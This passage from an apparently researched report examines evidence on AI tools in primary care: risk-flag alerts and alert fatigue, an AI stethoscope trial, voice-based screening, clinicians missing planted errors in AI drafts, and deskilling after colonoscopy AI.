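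In about half of the flagged visits, chosen at random, a pop-up window interrupted the clinician. In the others, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician could hover over them to open the same window. Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of visits with the interrupting pop-up and 4% of visits with the side-panel text.

Clinicians documented an assessment in only 22% of pop-up visits, so nearly half of the decisions to assess do not appear in the notes. With the silent flag, they documented one in 4% of visits. The year before, without any alert, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients at similar predicted risk, so there was no sign that the silent flag helped.

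These clinics treated neurological conditions such as movement and memory disorders, so the percentages may not hold in general practice, where patients and screening habits differ. The advantage of interrupting clinicians is more likely to carry over. Walsh and colleagues cite similar findings for heart-failure drugs, infection control and, in primary care, depression questionnaires. They also cite an estimate that 77% of people who die by suicide saw a primary care clinician in the year before, so these clinicians have many chances to ask about suicide risk.

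The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts. The patients' average predicted risk was a little over 3%, or about 19 expected attempts among the 561 people in the trial, but the records showed none in the 30 days after a visit. The model may have overestimated the risk in these clinics, or patients may have sought treatment elsewhere.

Interrupting clinicians works less well the more often it happens. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts after seeing too many, especially false ones. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) name it as one reason decision support often achieves less than it should. In the dementia example, a physician who follows up the first five flags has about a one-in-three chance of finding that all five were false. If they were, she might understandably give the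 sixth less attention.

Installing several tools makes this worse. If a clinic has five, for unrelated conditions, each with 90% specificity, then the chance that a patient with none of the conditions sets off at least one alert is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

A physician who saw 20 such patients in a day would receive false alerts about eight of them. The Vanderbilt trial could hardly test for fatigue from alerts this frequent, because its 71 clinicians received 289 pop-ups over six months, an average of about four each.

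### A stethoscope that many practices stopped using

The flags in Indianapolis and Tennessee appeared without any effort by the clinician. In a British trial called TRICORDER, GPs had to hold a device to the patient's chest for 15 seconds to get a flag. The device recorded the heart's sounds and electrical activity, and three algorithms checked for weak pumping, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease.

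The British Heart Foundation, which part-funded the trial, reported the results in August 2025 in *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients not examined with it. They were also 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease.

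The full paper, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026), leads with a different comparison, between 96 practices randomly assigned to receive the device and 109 assigned to continue without it. Over 12 months, the rate of new heart-failure diagnoses was 6% lower in the practices with the device (plausible range 14% lower to 2% higher), so giving practices the stethoscope did not increase detection. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that it did not significantly raise detection of the other two conditions either.

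The ratios reported in August compare patients whom a doctor chose to examine with matched patients at other practices. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that this comparison is no longer randomised. It depends on how well the researchers matched the patients, and they could link the necessary data for only about half of those examined. Under the TRICORDER protocol, clinicians used the device at their own discretion. They may well have used it on patients whose hearts they were already worried about, and more of those patients would have been diagnosed even without the device.

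The device might still work if practices used it more. Its 972 users recorded only 12,725 examinations, an average of 13 each. After 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf quotes one of the researchers, who attributed the decline in some practices to extra steps and poor links with the record system. False alarms may also have discouraged doctors, since two-thirds of the patients flagged for heart failure did not have it.

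A smaller study described by Hinze avoided the problem of low use by having trained coordinators operate an AI stethoscope on 357 patients aged 50 or over. The AI stethoscope detected 12 of the 13 cases of significant valve disease (92.3%), while an ordinary stethoscope detected 6 (46.2%). Its specificity was lower, at 86.9% compared with 95.6%, which meant about 30 more false alarms. Several of the researchers had worked for the manufacturer.

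### Software that analyses the consultation

The conversation between patient and physician may contain signs that never reach the record. *WATCH-SS*, a project on detecting cognitive impairment from speech, gives two examples: a patient may repeat herself several times during a visit or take a long time to answer. A physician who is busy with the patient's other problems may not notice. Some tools analyse the sound of the voice, including its pitch and pauses. Others analyse the words, so errors in the transcript can make their results less accurate.

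The best evaluation of a tool for flagging cognitive decline used ordinary visits. For *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment*, Colonel, Becker and colleagues (2025) recorded 787 patients aged 55 or over at primary care appointments in New York and gave each a standard test of memory and thinking. They trained a model on the sound of the recordings and tested it on 179 patients in Chicago. Sensitivity was 68.2%, specificity 63.6% and positive predictive value 30.4%. About one in five patients had an impairment, so a flag raised the probability only from roughly 20% to 30%. The researchers analysed the recordings after the visits, and no physician acted on a flag.

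Voice tools for depression have had a larger test, but not in clinics. Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, recruited 14,898 people through social media to answer "How was your day?" and complete a depression questionnaire. The software, made by Kintsugi, had 71.3% sensitivity and 73.5% specificity. It gave no result for one in five people in the test group, and the accuracy figures exclude them. Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi.

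The paper reports a positive predictive value of 69.3%, but about 45% of the volunteers scored as depressed. If the tool performed equally well in a population with the 8.6% prevalence that the paper gives for the United States, about 20% of the people it flagged would be depressed.

In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, Kintsugi describes how its tool would run in the background of a telehealth call and cue the clinician while remaining "invisible to the patient". This is convenient, but a patient who doesn't know that software is assessing her mood can't object to it. Kintsugi's founder, Chang, has since announced in *Kintsugi’s Next Chapter* that the company is closing and releasing its technology for anyone to use.

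The rest of the field is not much closer to clinical use. *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 evaluations, all but one on depression. Only 32% tested the model on independently collected data, and only 8% took place in a working clinical or community setting.

Results can also depend on how researchers define depression. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* tested one model on the same recordings of pregnant women against two depression questionnaires. It measured the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen depressed woman above one who isn't depressed, so 0.5 is chance. The model reached 0.645 on the first questionnaire and 0.510 on the second. The paper suggests that the second questionnaire may partly pick up bodily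 effects of pregnancy.

Software that looks for missed diagnoses in a transcript has had even less testing. Zhou, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM to identify missed information in patient-physician communication*, used a language model to check whether physicians had asked about habits such as smoking, taken a medical history and examined the patient. Their data were 98 transcripts of visits for the common cold and 50 artificial transcripts. When physicians had asked about habits, the model failed to recognise it 22% of the time, and each failure would produce a false alert. All the physicians had diagnosed their patients correctly, so the study could not show whether the software would catch a missed disease.

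Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, came closer to answering that question. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose cases were chosen to be difficult. In some, an AI system listened and suggested diagnoses and further questions. The doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the system took 10.7% longer. Without it, the doctors could not look anything up, although they could in practice. One of the three researchers works for the system's maker. No real patients took part, so the benefit in a clinic remains unknown.

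### Patients without a flag

False reassurance occurs when a clinician or patient takes the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong. In the dementia example, the absence of a flag is fairly good evidence, since only 6 of the 879 unflagged patients (0.7%) have the disease, compared with 3% of all patients. Relying on it becomes dangerous when the physician has other evidence. A patient who asks the same question three times is no longer a typical unflagged patient, and her physician should not let the lack of a flag outweigh that repetition.

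The Indianapolis trial suggests how many patients this could affect. In the clinics with both tools, 1,825 patients did not complete the survey. Within a year, 24.0% of those the algorithm had flagged received a diagnosis, as did 11.3% of those it had not. Because the unflagged group was larger, it accounted for 131 of the 290 diagnoses, or 45%. If physicians had assessed only the patients the algorithm flagged, many of these 131 would presumably have gone without a diagnosis.

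A missing flag can also mean that the software had too little data. The trial included only patients with at least three years of electronic records, so someone who had just moved to the area would not have qualified. If the screen looks the same for "low risk" and "no score", a physician can't tell which patients the software has assessed.

Patients who received worse care in the past may be less likely to be flagged. Colonel and colleagues note that clinicians recognise cognitive impairment less often in older people from minority groups. Two groups of 1,000 patients might each include 30 people with dementia, of whom physicians have diagnosed 20 in the first group and 10 in the second. An algorithm trained on those diagnoses can assign half the risk to patients like those in the second group, and flag fewer of them. Fewer then receive a diagnosis, and the group's records go into the training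 data for the next version.

Testing the algorithm against the same records would not reveal the error. The records count the 20 undiagnosed people in the second group as healthy, so the test scores the algorithm as correct each time it fails to flag one of them. Colonel and colleagues avoided this problem by testing every participant instead of relying on past diagnoses, but they recruited only English speakers.

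Unequal access to the tool has a similar effect. In Indianapolis, the survey went out through the online portal, where only 40% of the health system's older patients had an active account. Kintsugi's software detected 74.0% of depressed women but 59.3% of depressed men, possibly because only 27% of the people whose voices it was trained on were men.

### Adding attention or rationing it

In all three trials, the flags were added to ordinary care. If the dementia algorithm missed a patient, her doctor could still notice at a visit that she was confused. If a clinic instead uses the same software to decide who gets a memory assessment or a nurse's call at all, everyone below the threshold is left under escalation only.

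How much this matters depends on what clinicians do with the flags. In the example of 30 people with dementia, assume that physicians would find 10 of them in a year without software. If they continue their usual practice and also follow up every flag, they find the 24 flagged patients and perhaps two of the other six, for a total of 26. If they assess only flagged patients, they find 24. Because that is still far more than 10, there is a case for using software to decide who gets assessed when assessments are scarce.

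But clinicians don't follow up every flag. If they followed up 42% of them, the rate for the Vanderbilt pop-ups, which were for a different condition, they would find about 10 of the 24 flagged patients. If ordinary care continued alongside the flags, clinicians would also find about a third of the remaining 20, for a total of about 17. If the flags replaced ordinary care, the total would stay at about 10, no better than without the software, and nobody would be looking for the six people the software missed.

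## Experiments in which doctors were given wrong AI drafts and advice

The estimate that a physician might sign one serious scribe error every two working weeks relied on a guess that she would miss one error in ten. Researchers can measure how many errors doctors miss by giving them AI output containing known errors. In the experiment closest to everyday primary care, at least 65% of doctors missed each error.

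### Why researchers plant errors

Researchers who insert errors into AI drafts themselves, or who use cases with an established answer, can count the errors that physicians miss. This count isn't possible in a working clinic, where nobody knows in advance which drafts are wrong.

How often doctors agree with the software is a poor measure of how much they rely on it, because both can make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich and colleagues had their AI system suggest diagnoses in every simulated consultation but showed them to the doctor in only about half. In 51 consultations the doctor saw a wrong suggestion, and in 29 of these (56.9%) the doctor's first diagnosis matched it. In another 47 the doctor did not see the wrong suggestion, but the diagnosis still matched it in 19 (40.4%). The cases were difficult, and presumably the same misleading symptoms led both the doctor and the AI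 to the wrong diagnosis. The difference between the two percentages could be due to chance.

It is better to record the doctor's answer before showing the advice. If the two agree, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, the final answer reveals nothing about reliance. If they disagree, researchers can calculate two rates:

self-reliance = right answers the doctor kept ÷ cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong

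AI reliance = wrong answers the doctor corrected ÷ cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI right

A doctor with perfect judgement scores 100% on both. Low self-reliance means over-reliance, and low AI reliance means under-reliance.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used this method with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 written questions, saw an answer to each from an AI system that cites medical sources, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Some researchers only compare people's performance with and without AI, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). Here, that comparison would have hidden how often physicians gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI, which happened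 in 17 of 48 cases. Self-reliance, the share of those 48 cases in which physicians kept their right answer, was 64.6%, and AI reliance was 64.3%.

Low self-reliance doesn't prove that a doctor was careless. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between how often people follow advice and how well they can tell good advice from bad. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, the software is right 85% of the time, and she can't tell when it is wrong, she does best by following it every time. This still counts as over-reliance whenever her own answer was right and the software's was wrong.

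### Four wrong drafts among eighteen

For a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to answer messages from fictitious patients. Each physician had 18 AI drafts to review and edit, four of which contained a significant error. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth answered a message about a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening lack of insulin, with general advice about stomach viruses.

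According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and between 35 and 45% sent the wrong drafts unedited. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis. One physician corrected all four errors, and each of the others sent at least one wrong reply.

These figures imply that, for each wrong draft, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the text but missed the error. This is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from how many notes clinicians leave unedited.

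In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 80% said it reduced their mental workload. Fifteen of the 20 believed the drafts were safe to use. Since only one physician had caught every error, at least 14 of those 15 had sent a patient a draft that still contained an error.

If physicians missed 65% of the serious errors in scribe drafts, the physician in the earlier example would sign off on about seven serious errors every two working weeks instead of one. The comparison with message drafts is loose because she was present at the visit the scribe describes and can check the draft against her memory, whereas a message may come from someone she last saw a year ago. The sample was also small. If 13 of 20 physicians missed an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82%.

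Every participant worked from AI drafts, so the study shows how badly physicians can check a draft, but not whether they would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

### Flawed advice for doctors trained in AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, ignore them, or use conventional reference sources.

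The researchers randomly chose 22 of the physicians to receive the six recommendations unmodified. For the other 22, they inserted errors into three of the recommendations. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the errors as subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

Three reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

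The effect of wrong advice on an individual case was probably larger, because the flawed group received sound advice on half of its cases. If the physicians did as well as the control group on those cases, they scored about 28 points lower on the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

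The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. In the registration that MedPath copied, the best top diagnosis earns 18 points and a correct supporting finding earns one. AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), which the researchers filed before the trial, allotted only two points to the top diagnosis. The heavier weighting probably widened the overall gap, since the groups differed most on that item. The groups would still have differed without the heavier weighting, but the 14-point gap is not a direct measure of harm.

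The paper attributes the gap to automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI. If these physicians would have averaged 78% alone, then sound advice raised one group's score by about 7 points and flawed advice lowered the other's by about 5, and only the 5-point drop is harm. Even a physician who caught every planted error and relied on her own judgement instead would have scored lower than colleagues who had good advice on all six cases. The trial does show that the quality of the advice still affected physicians' scores after 20 hours of training.

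*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study in which wrong AI advice reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 223 health professionals to below what it had been without advice.

### What experiments in 2026 add

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial from the same researchers, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Both groups received the flawed recommendations, but only one also received a warning signal. The trial therefore doesn't replicate the earlier one. It can show whether the signal helped, which is a question for the discussion of remedies, but not how much flawed advice worsens diagnoses.

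A larger study in *Nature Medicine* seems to contradict the Pakistani result. Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, with a tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to the tool more, but physicians also deferred more when they saw its answer before forming their own. This may help reconcile the two studies, because the Pakistani trial did not require physicians to work through a case before opening the recommendation.

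Studies disagree partly because they calculate automation bias rates differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% among pathology experts, who gave up a correct judgement for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments. This is lower than the results from dermatology, but the 560 include every assessment made with AI, even those where the advice was right. Calculated the same way, the rate in the study by Chanda and colleagues would be 2% (17 of 736), although the physicians gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where the AI could have misled them.

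### Why capable doctors accept wrong answers

Anchoring means that a first answer biases later judgement towards it. A physician who opens the message about the sick child and sees a draft about stomach viruses will tend to ask whether the symptoms fit a stomach virus, and vomiting does. To find the ketoacidosis, she has to ask what else could cause the symptoms, and nothing in the draft prompts that question.

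Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

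Fluent writing may add to the effect. A colleague who writes a clear, well-organised assessment has usually understood the case, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the studies it identified did not directly test whether fluency makes automation bias more likely. The best evidence comes from the laypeople in Xu's study, for whom the AI's explanations produced the largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right, about 13%, and the largest loss when it was wrong, about 21%. The physicians in the study did not show this pattern.

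Doctors also seem to search less once an answer appears to have support, even though citations are meant to help them check it. When Chanda's physicians thought that none of the citations supported a wrong AI answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and cause could run the other way, since a physician already leaning towards the AI's answer may read its sources more generously. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians described in *From model failure to system harm*, systematically biased AI reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and explaining the AI's output with marked-up images did not significantly protect the clinicians.

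Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for documents at least weekly. These users said they checked an average of 70% of its output line by line. Those who trusted it more tended to check less, although the link was modest. Nearly two-thirds had found an error that could have affected a patient. People may well overstate how carefully they read, so the true share checked is probably below 70%.

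People also miss things because they rarely find them. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, readers were more likely to miss the same breast cancers when 1% of cases had the disease than when 50% did. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people sorting items also missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one condition, where individuals missed over half of the rare targets, pooling more people's judgements raised the miss rate.

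Seeing the software fail can restore attention, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent on non-medical tasks, some of which had defects that were not visible on the screen. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are only suggestive, but a physician who catches one bad draft may be less attentive again by the time the next one arrives.

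### Why a better tool leaves errors that are harder to catch

Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 replies and gets 100 wrong. In 70 of the wrong drafts the error is obvious, such as advice meant for a child in a reply to an adult, and the physician catches 80% of these. The other 30 read like sound advice, and she catches 20% of them. She therefore corrects 62 errors (56 obvious ones and 6 that read like sound advice), and the other 38 reach patients.

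The developer then improves the tool. Obvious errors are easier to find and fix, so suppose 10 of them remain, along with 20 subtle ones. If the physician reads exactly as before, she catches 8 of the obvious errors and 4 of the subtle ones, or 12 of the 30. Her catch rate has dropped from 62% to 40%, though her skill and effort haven't changed. Because errors are now rare, she also begins to skim. If skimming halves her chance of catching each kind of error, she catches only 6.

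| | Errors in 1,000 drafts | Caught | Reach patients | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 100 | 62 | 38 | 62% |
| Better tool, same attention | 30 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Better tool, less attention | 30 | 6 | 24 | 20% |

Patients are still safer with the better tool, but a smaller improvement could leave them worse off. If the tool made 60 errors instead of 100 and the share the physician caught fell to 30%, 42 errors would reach patients instead of 38.

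The physician also catches far fewer errors in the same reading time with the better tool. Checking 1,000 drafts at 30 seconds each takes a little over eight hours. She catches an error about every eight minutes with the original tool, and about every 83 minutes with the better one if she skims. A clinic manager could reasonably ask whether that is a good use of her day.

She can't tell from her own experience how many errors she misses. At 20 drafts a day, the better tool makes an error roughly every other working day, but she notices one only about every eight working days. From the errors she notices, she would estimate its error rate at 0.6% instead of the actual 3%, and that low estimate gives her a reason to skim even more.

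### How far the results apply to real clinics

Participants in simulations may have read less carefully than they would at work, because a bad reply couldn't harm a patient. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to this objection. In one live system it covers, clinicians used 17.5% of AI drafts at first and 35.8% later, and they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Doctors who ignore most drafts can't pass on many of the errors in them. These were early systems, though, and doctors may use more drafts as the systems improve.

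A randomised trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors were copying AI content. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes of physicians in the chatbot groups from those of physicians without the chatbot. This suggests the physicians weren't copying wholesale, but no errors were planted in the AI summaries, so the trial doesn't show what physicians would have done with a wrong one.

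Planted errors are also more frequent than natural ones. They made up 22% of the drafts in Biro's simulation and half of the cases in the flawed group in Pakistan. In one study in the review by Hu and colleagues, about 7% of AI replies to hypothetical cancer patients were judged to risk severe harm or death, and 5.3% of the scribe drafts at Davis had a potentially serious error. Multiplying an experiment's miss rate by its error rate would therefore exaggerate the danger to patients. But the work on rare targets suggests that doctors would miss a larger share of errors in a clinic, where errors are rarer. Biro and colleagues suspected that even in their simulation, the run of good drafts had made the physicians less attentive.

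Counting only the AI errors that doctors miss leaves out the human errors that AI prevents. In Chanda's study, which included both, the AI's answer led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to change 23 right answers to wrong ones. Cusacovich and colleagues found that the balance may depend on how hard the case is. In the hardest quarter of their cases, doctors were 43.9 percentage points more accurate with AI, but in the easiest quarter they were 7.7 points less accurate. This was an exploratory analysis of a small study, so it supports further testing more than a change in practice.

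The counts in Chanda's study imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians who reviewed its answers were right in 82.6%. The physicians would have done better on average by accepting every answer. They got 31 answers right by resisting wrong advice, but got 61 wrong by rejecting correct advice. A trial in Kenya shows that clinicians ignoring sound advice is a problem in real clinics too. But Chanda's study used exam-style questions, in which the physician and the software had the same facts. In practice, a physician may know something about a patient that the software doesn't, such as a fall in the kitchen, and experiments built on written questions can't measure how much that knowledge helps.

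## Loss of skill: the Polish colonoscopy study and what it means for primary care

The experiments with planted errors measured how doctors responded to wrong advice on a single day. Months of working with AI might also change how well doctors perform without it. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland gave the first clinical evidence of such a change, though later studies have not found a lasting one.

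### Three kinds of skill loss

Deskilling can only happen to a doctor who once had the ability. A trainee who has used dosing software since her first week may never have learned to set a dose herself, which educators call never-skilling. Mis-skilling means picking up the software's faults. If the software doesn't account for a patient's falls when it proposes a dose, a doctor who learns from it may come to overlook them too. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, take the three terms from an earlier framework for supervising trainees who use AI.

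A doctor over-relies on AI when she accepts wrong output in a particular case. Skill loss persists between cases and shows only when the AI is absent or wrong. A fully skilled physician can still over-rely when she is in a hurry, and a deskilled physician may work safely for years with a good tool. But over-reliance can lead to skill loss. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes deskilling as the result of many acts of delegation, each of which may have been reasonable. A deskilled physician is then less likely to notice wrong output.

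According to the same paper, deskilling is the easiest of the three to see, because the doctor once performed better, and in principle the easiest to reverse, by having the doctor practise the skill again. A trainee who never had the skill has no earlier performance to compare with.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

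*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres, in Tychy, Wodzisław Śląski, Radom and Gorzów Wielkopolski. The centres introduced AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021, for a trial in which the software switched itself on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before AI was introduced, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

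Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the true fall is this large, they would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (plausible range 11 to 47% lower). The rate dropped at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

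### Whether the AI caused the fall

All the doctors in the study got the AI, so there is no comparison group without it. Other things also changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations that qualified for the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Because screening had stopped, the doctors may not have had more work overall, but they were probably seeing a different mix of patients.

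The patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for both barely changed the result. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in each period, so the researchers could not fully adjust for it. They also had no data on withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the tube out.

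Detection with the AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both on days with AI and on days without it, as it did. Deskilling could produce the same pattern if the AI made up for only part of what the doctors had stopped seeing. A comparison group of endoscopists working without AI through the same winter could have helped to separate the two explanations.

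*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds a published objection that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. I expect this objection deserves less weight than it has been given.

The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This is a drop of a fifth, as in the main result, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not fall, but so few were found that the study could easily have missed a drop of that size.

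A bigger problem is that the fall was uneven. The five women among the endoscopists did about a quarter of the examinations, and their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The five women therefore account for about two-thirds of the overall drop. Detection rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they started highest. Doctors who have had an unusually good autumn tend to do worse in winter with or without AI, but this explains the overall drop only if the autumn was unusually good across the four centres combined.

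Doctors with decades of experience are also unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. In a reply to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the bowel wall when they had AI, which suggests that they were waiting for its markers. If this happened in Poland, the doctors lost the habit of searching more than the ability to recognise adenomas, and they might regain that habit quickly.

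### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any loss of skill lasts. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

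| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's detection differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than at the start (plausible range 24% lower to 12% higher), which makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. But the AI had never improved their detection, so they may not have relied on it much. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, because the last phase came about 17 months after the first. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that last phase.

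The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before the final measurement, whereas the Polish doctors were still alternating between days with it and days without. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be of little help in a clinic that uses AI routinely and occasionally loses access to it for a few hours.

A three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in detection during examinations without AI. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, doctors who already had high detection rates improved. Some of the researchers had developed the AI system, and three years of practice might have improved detection anyway. None of the three studies used the most direct test, which would be to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for months and then test them unaided.

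### What carries over to primary care

No published study appears to have measured GPs' unaided history-taking or diagnosis before and after they worked with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for studies of unaided performance in any specialty up to August 2026 and appraised only the Polish study. Any claim that GPs lose skill is therefore inferred from other doctors doing other tasks.

The risk to a GP's history-taking skills depends on the tool. A scribe leaves the physician to ask the questions, while software that interviews the patient first takes away some of that practice. *Knowledge Engine, Wisdom System* gives the example of a GP whose conversation with a patient revealed bereavement, caring duties, family stress and trouble with transport. A doctor who mostly reads summaries has fewer chances to learn which passing remarks deserve a follow-up question.

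GPs weigh probabilities when they judge, for instance, how likely it is that a patient's chest pain comes from the heart. A GP who reads the software's list of diagnoses before making her own estimate gets no practice at making one. Feedback is also poorer than in colonoscopy, where a laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma. A GP who sends a patient home may never learn what caused the pain.

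Of a GP's skills, noticing what does not fit is the closest to an endoscopist's search of the bowel wall, because both require the doctor to look without being told where. The Polish doctors may have started waiting for the AI's marker. If so, a GP who expects software to flag early dementia might also stop listening for repeated questions.

General practice may offer some protection against loss of skill, because the work is varied and GPs use the same reasoning in many consultations without AI. But any loss would be harder to detect. An endoscopy centre can calculate each doctor's detection rate every few months, while general practice has no comparable measure of how often a GP notices that a patient's story doesn't make sense.

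### Doctors who train with AI

In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard writes that she is confident she has mastered what doctors do, and uses AI to keep up with facts. Her students have not reached that point, but they have a strong reason to use AI early, which is the time it could save them. Raka and colleagues cite the five-centre scribe study, in which resident physicians, who are still training, saved 94 minutes in the record per eight hours of scheduled time, compared with 13 minutes for all scribe users.

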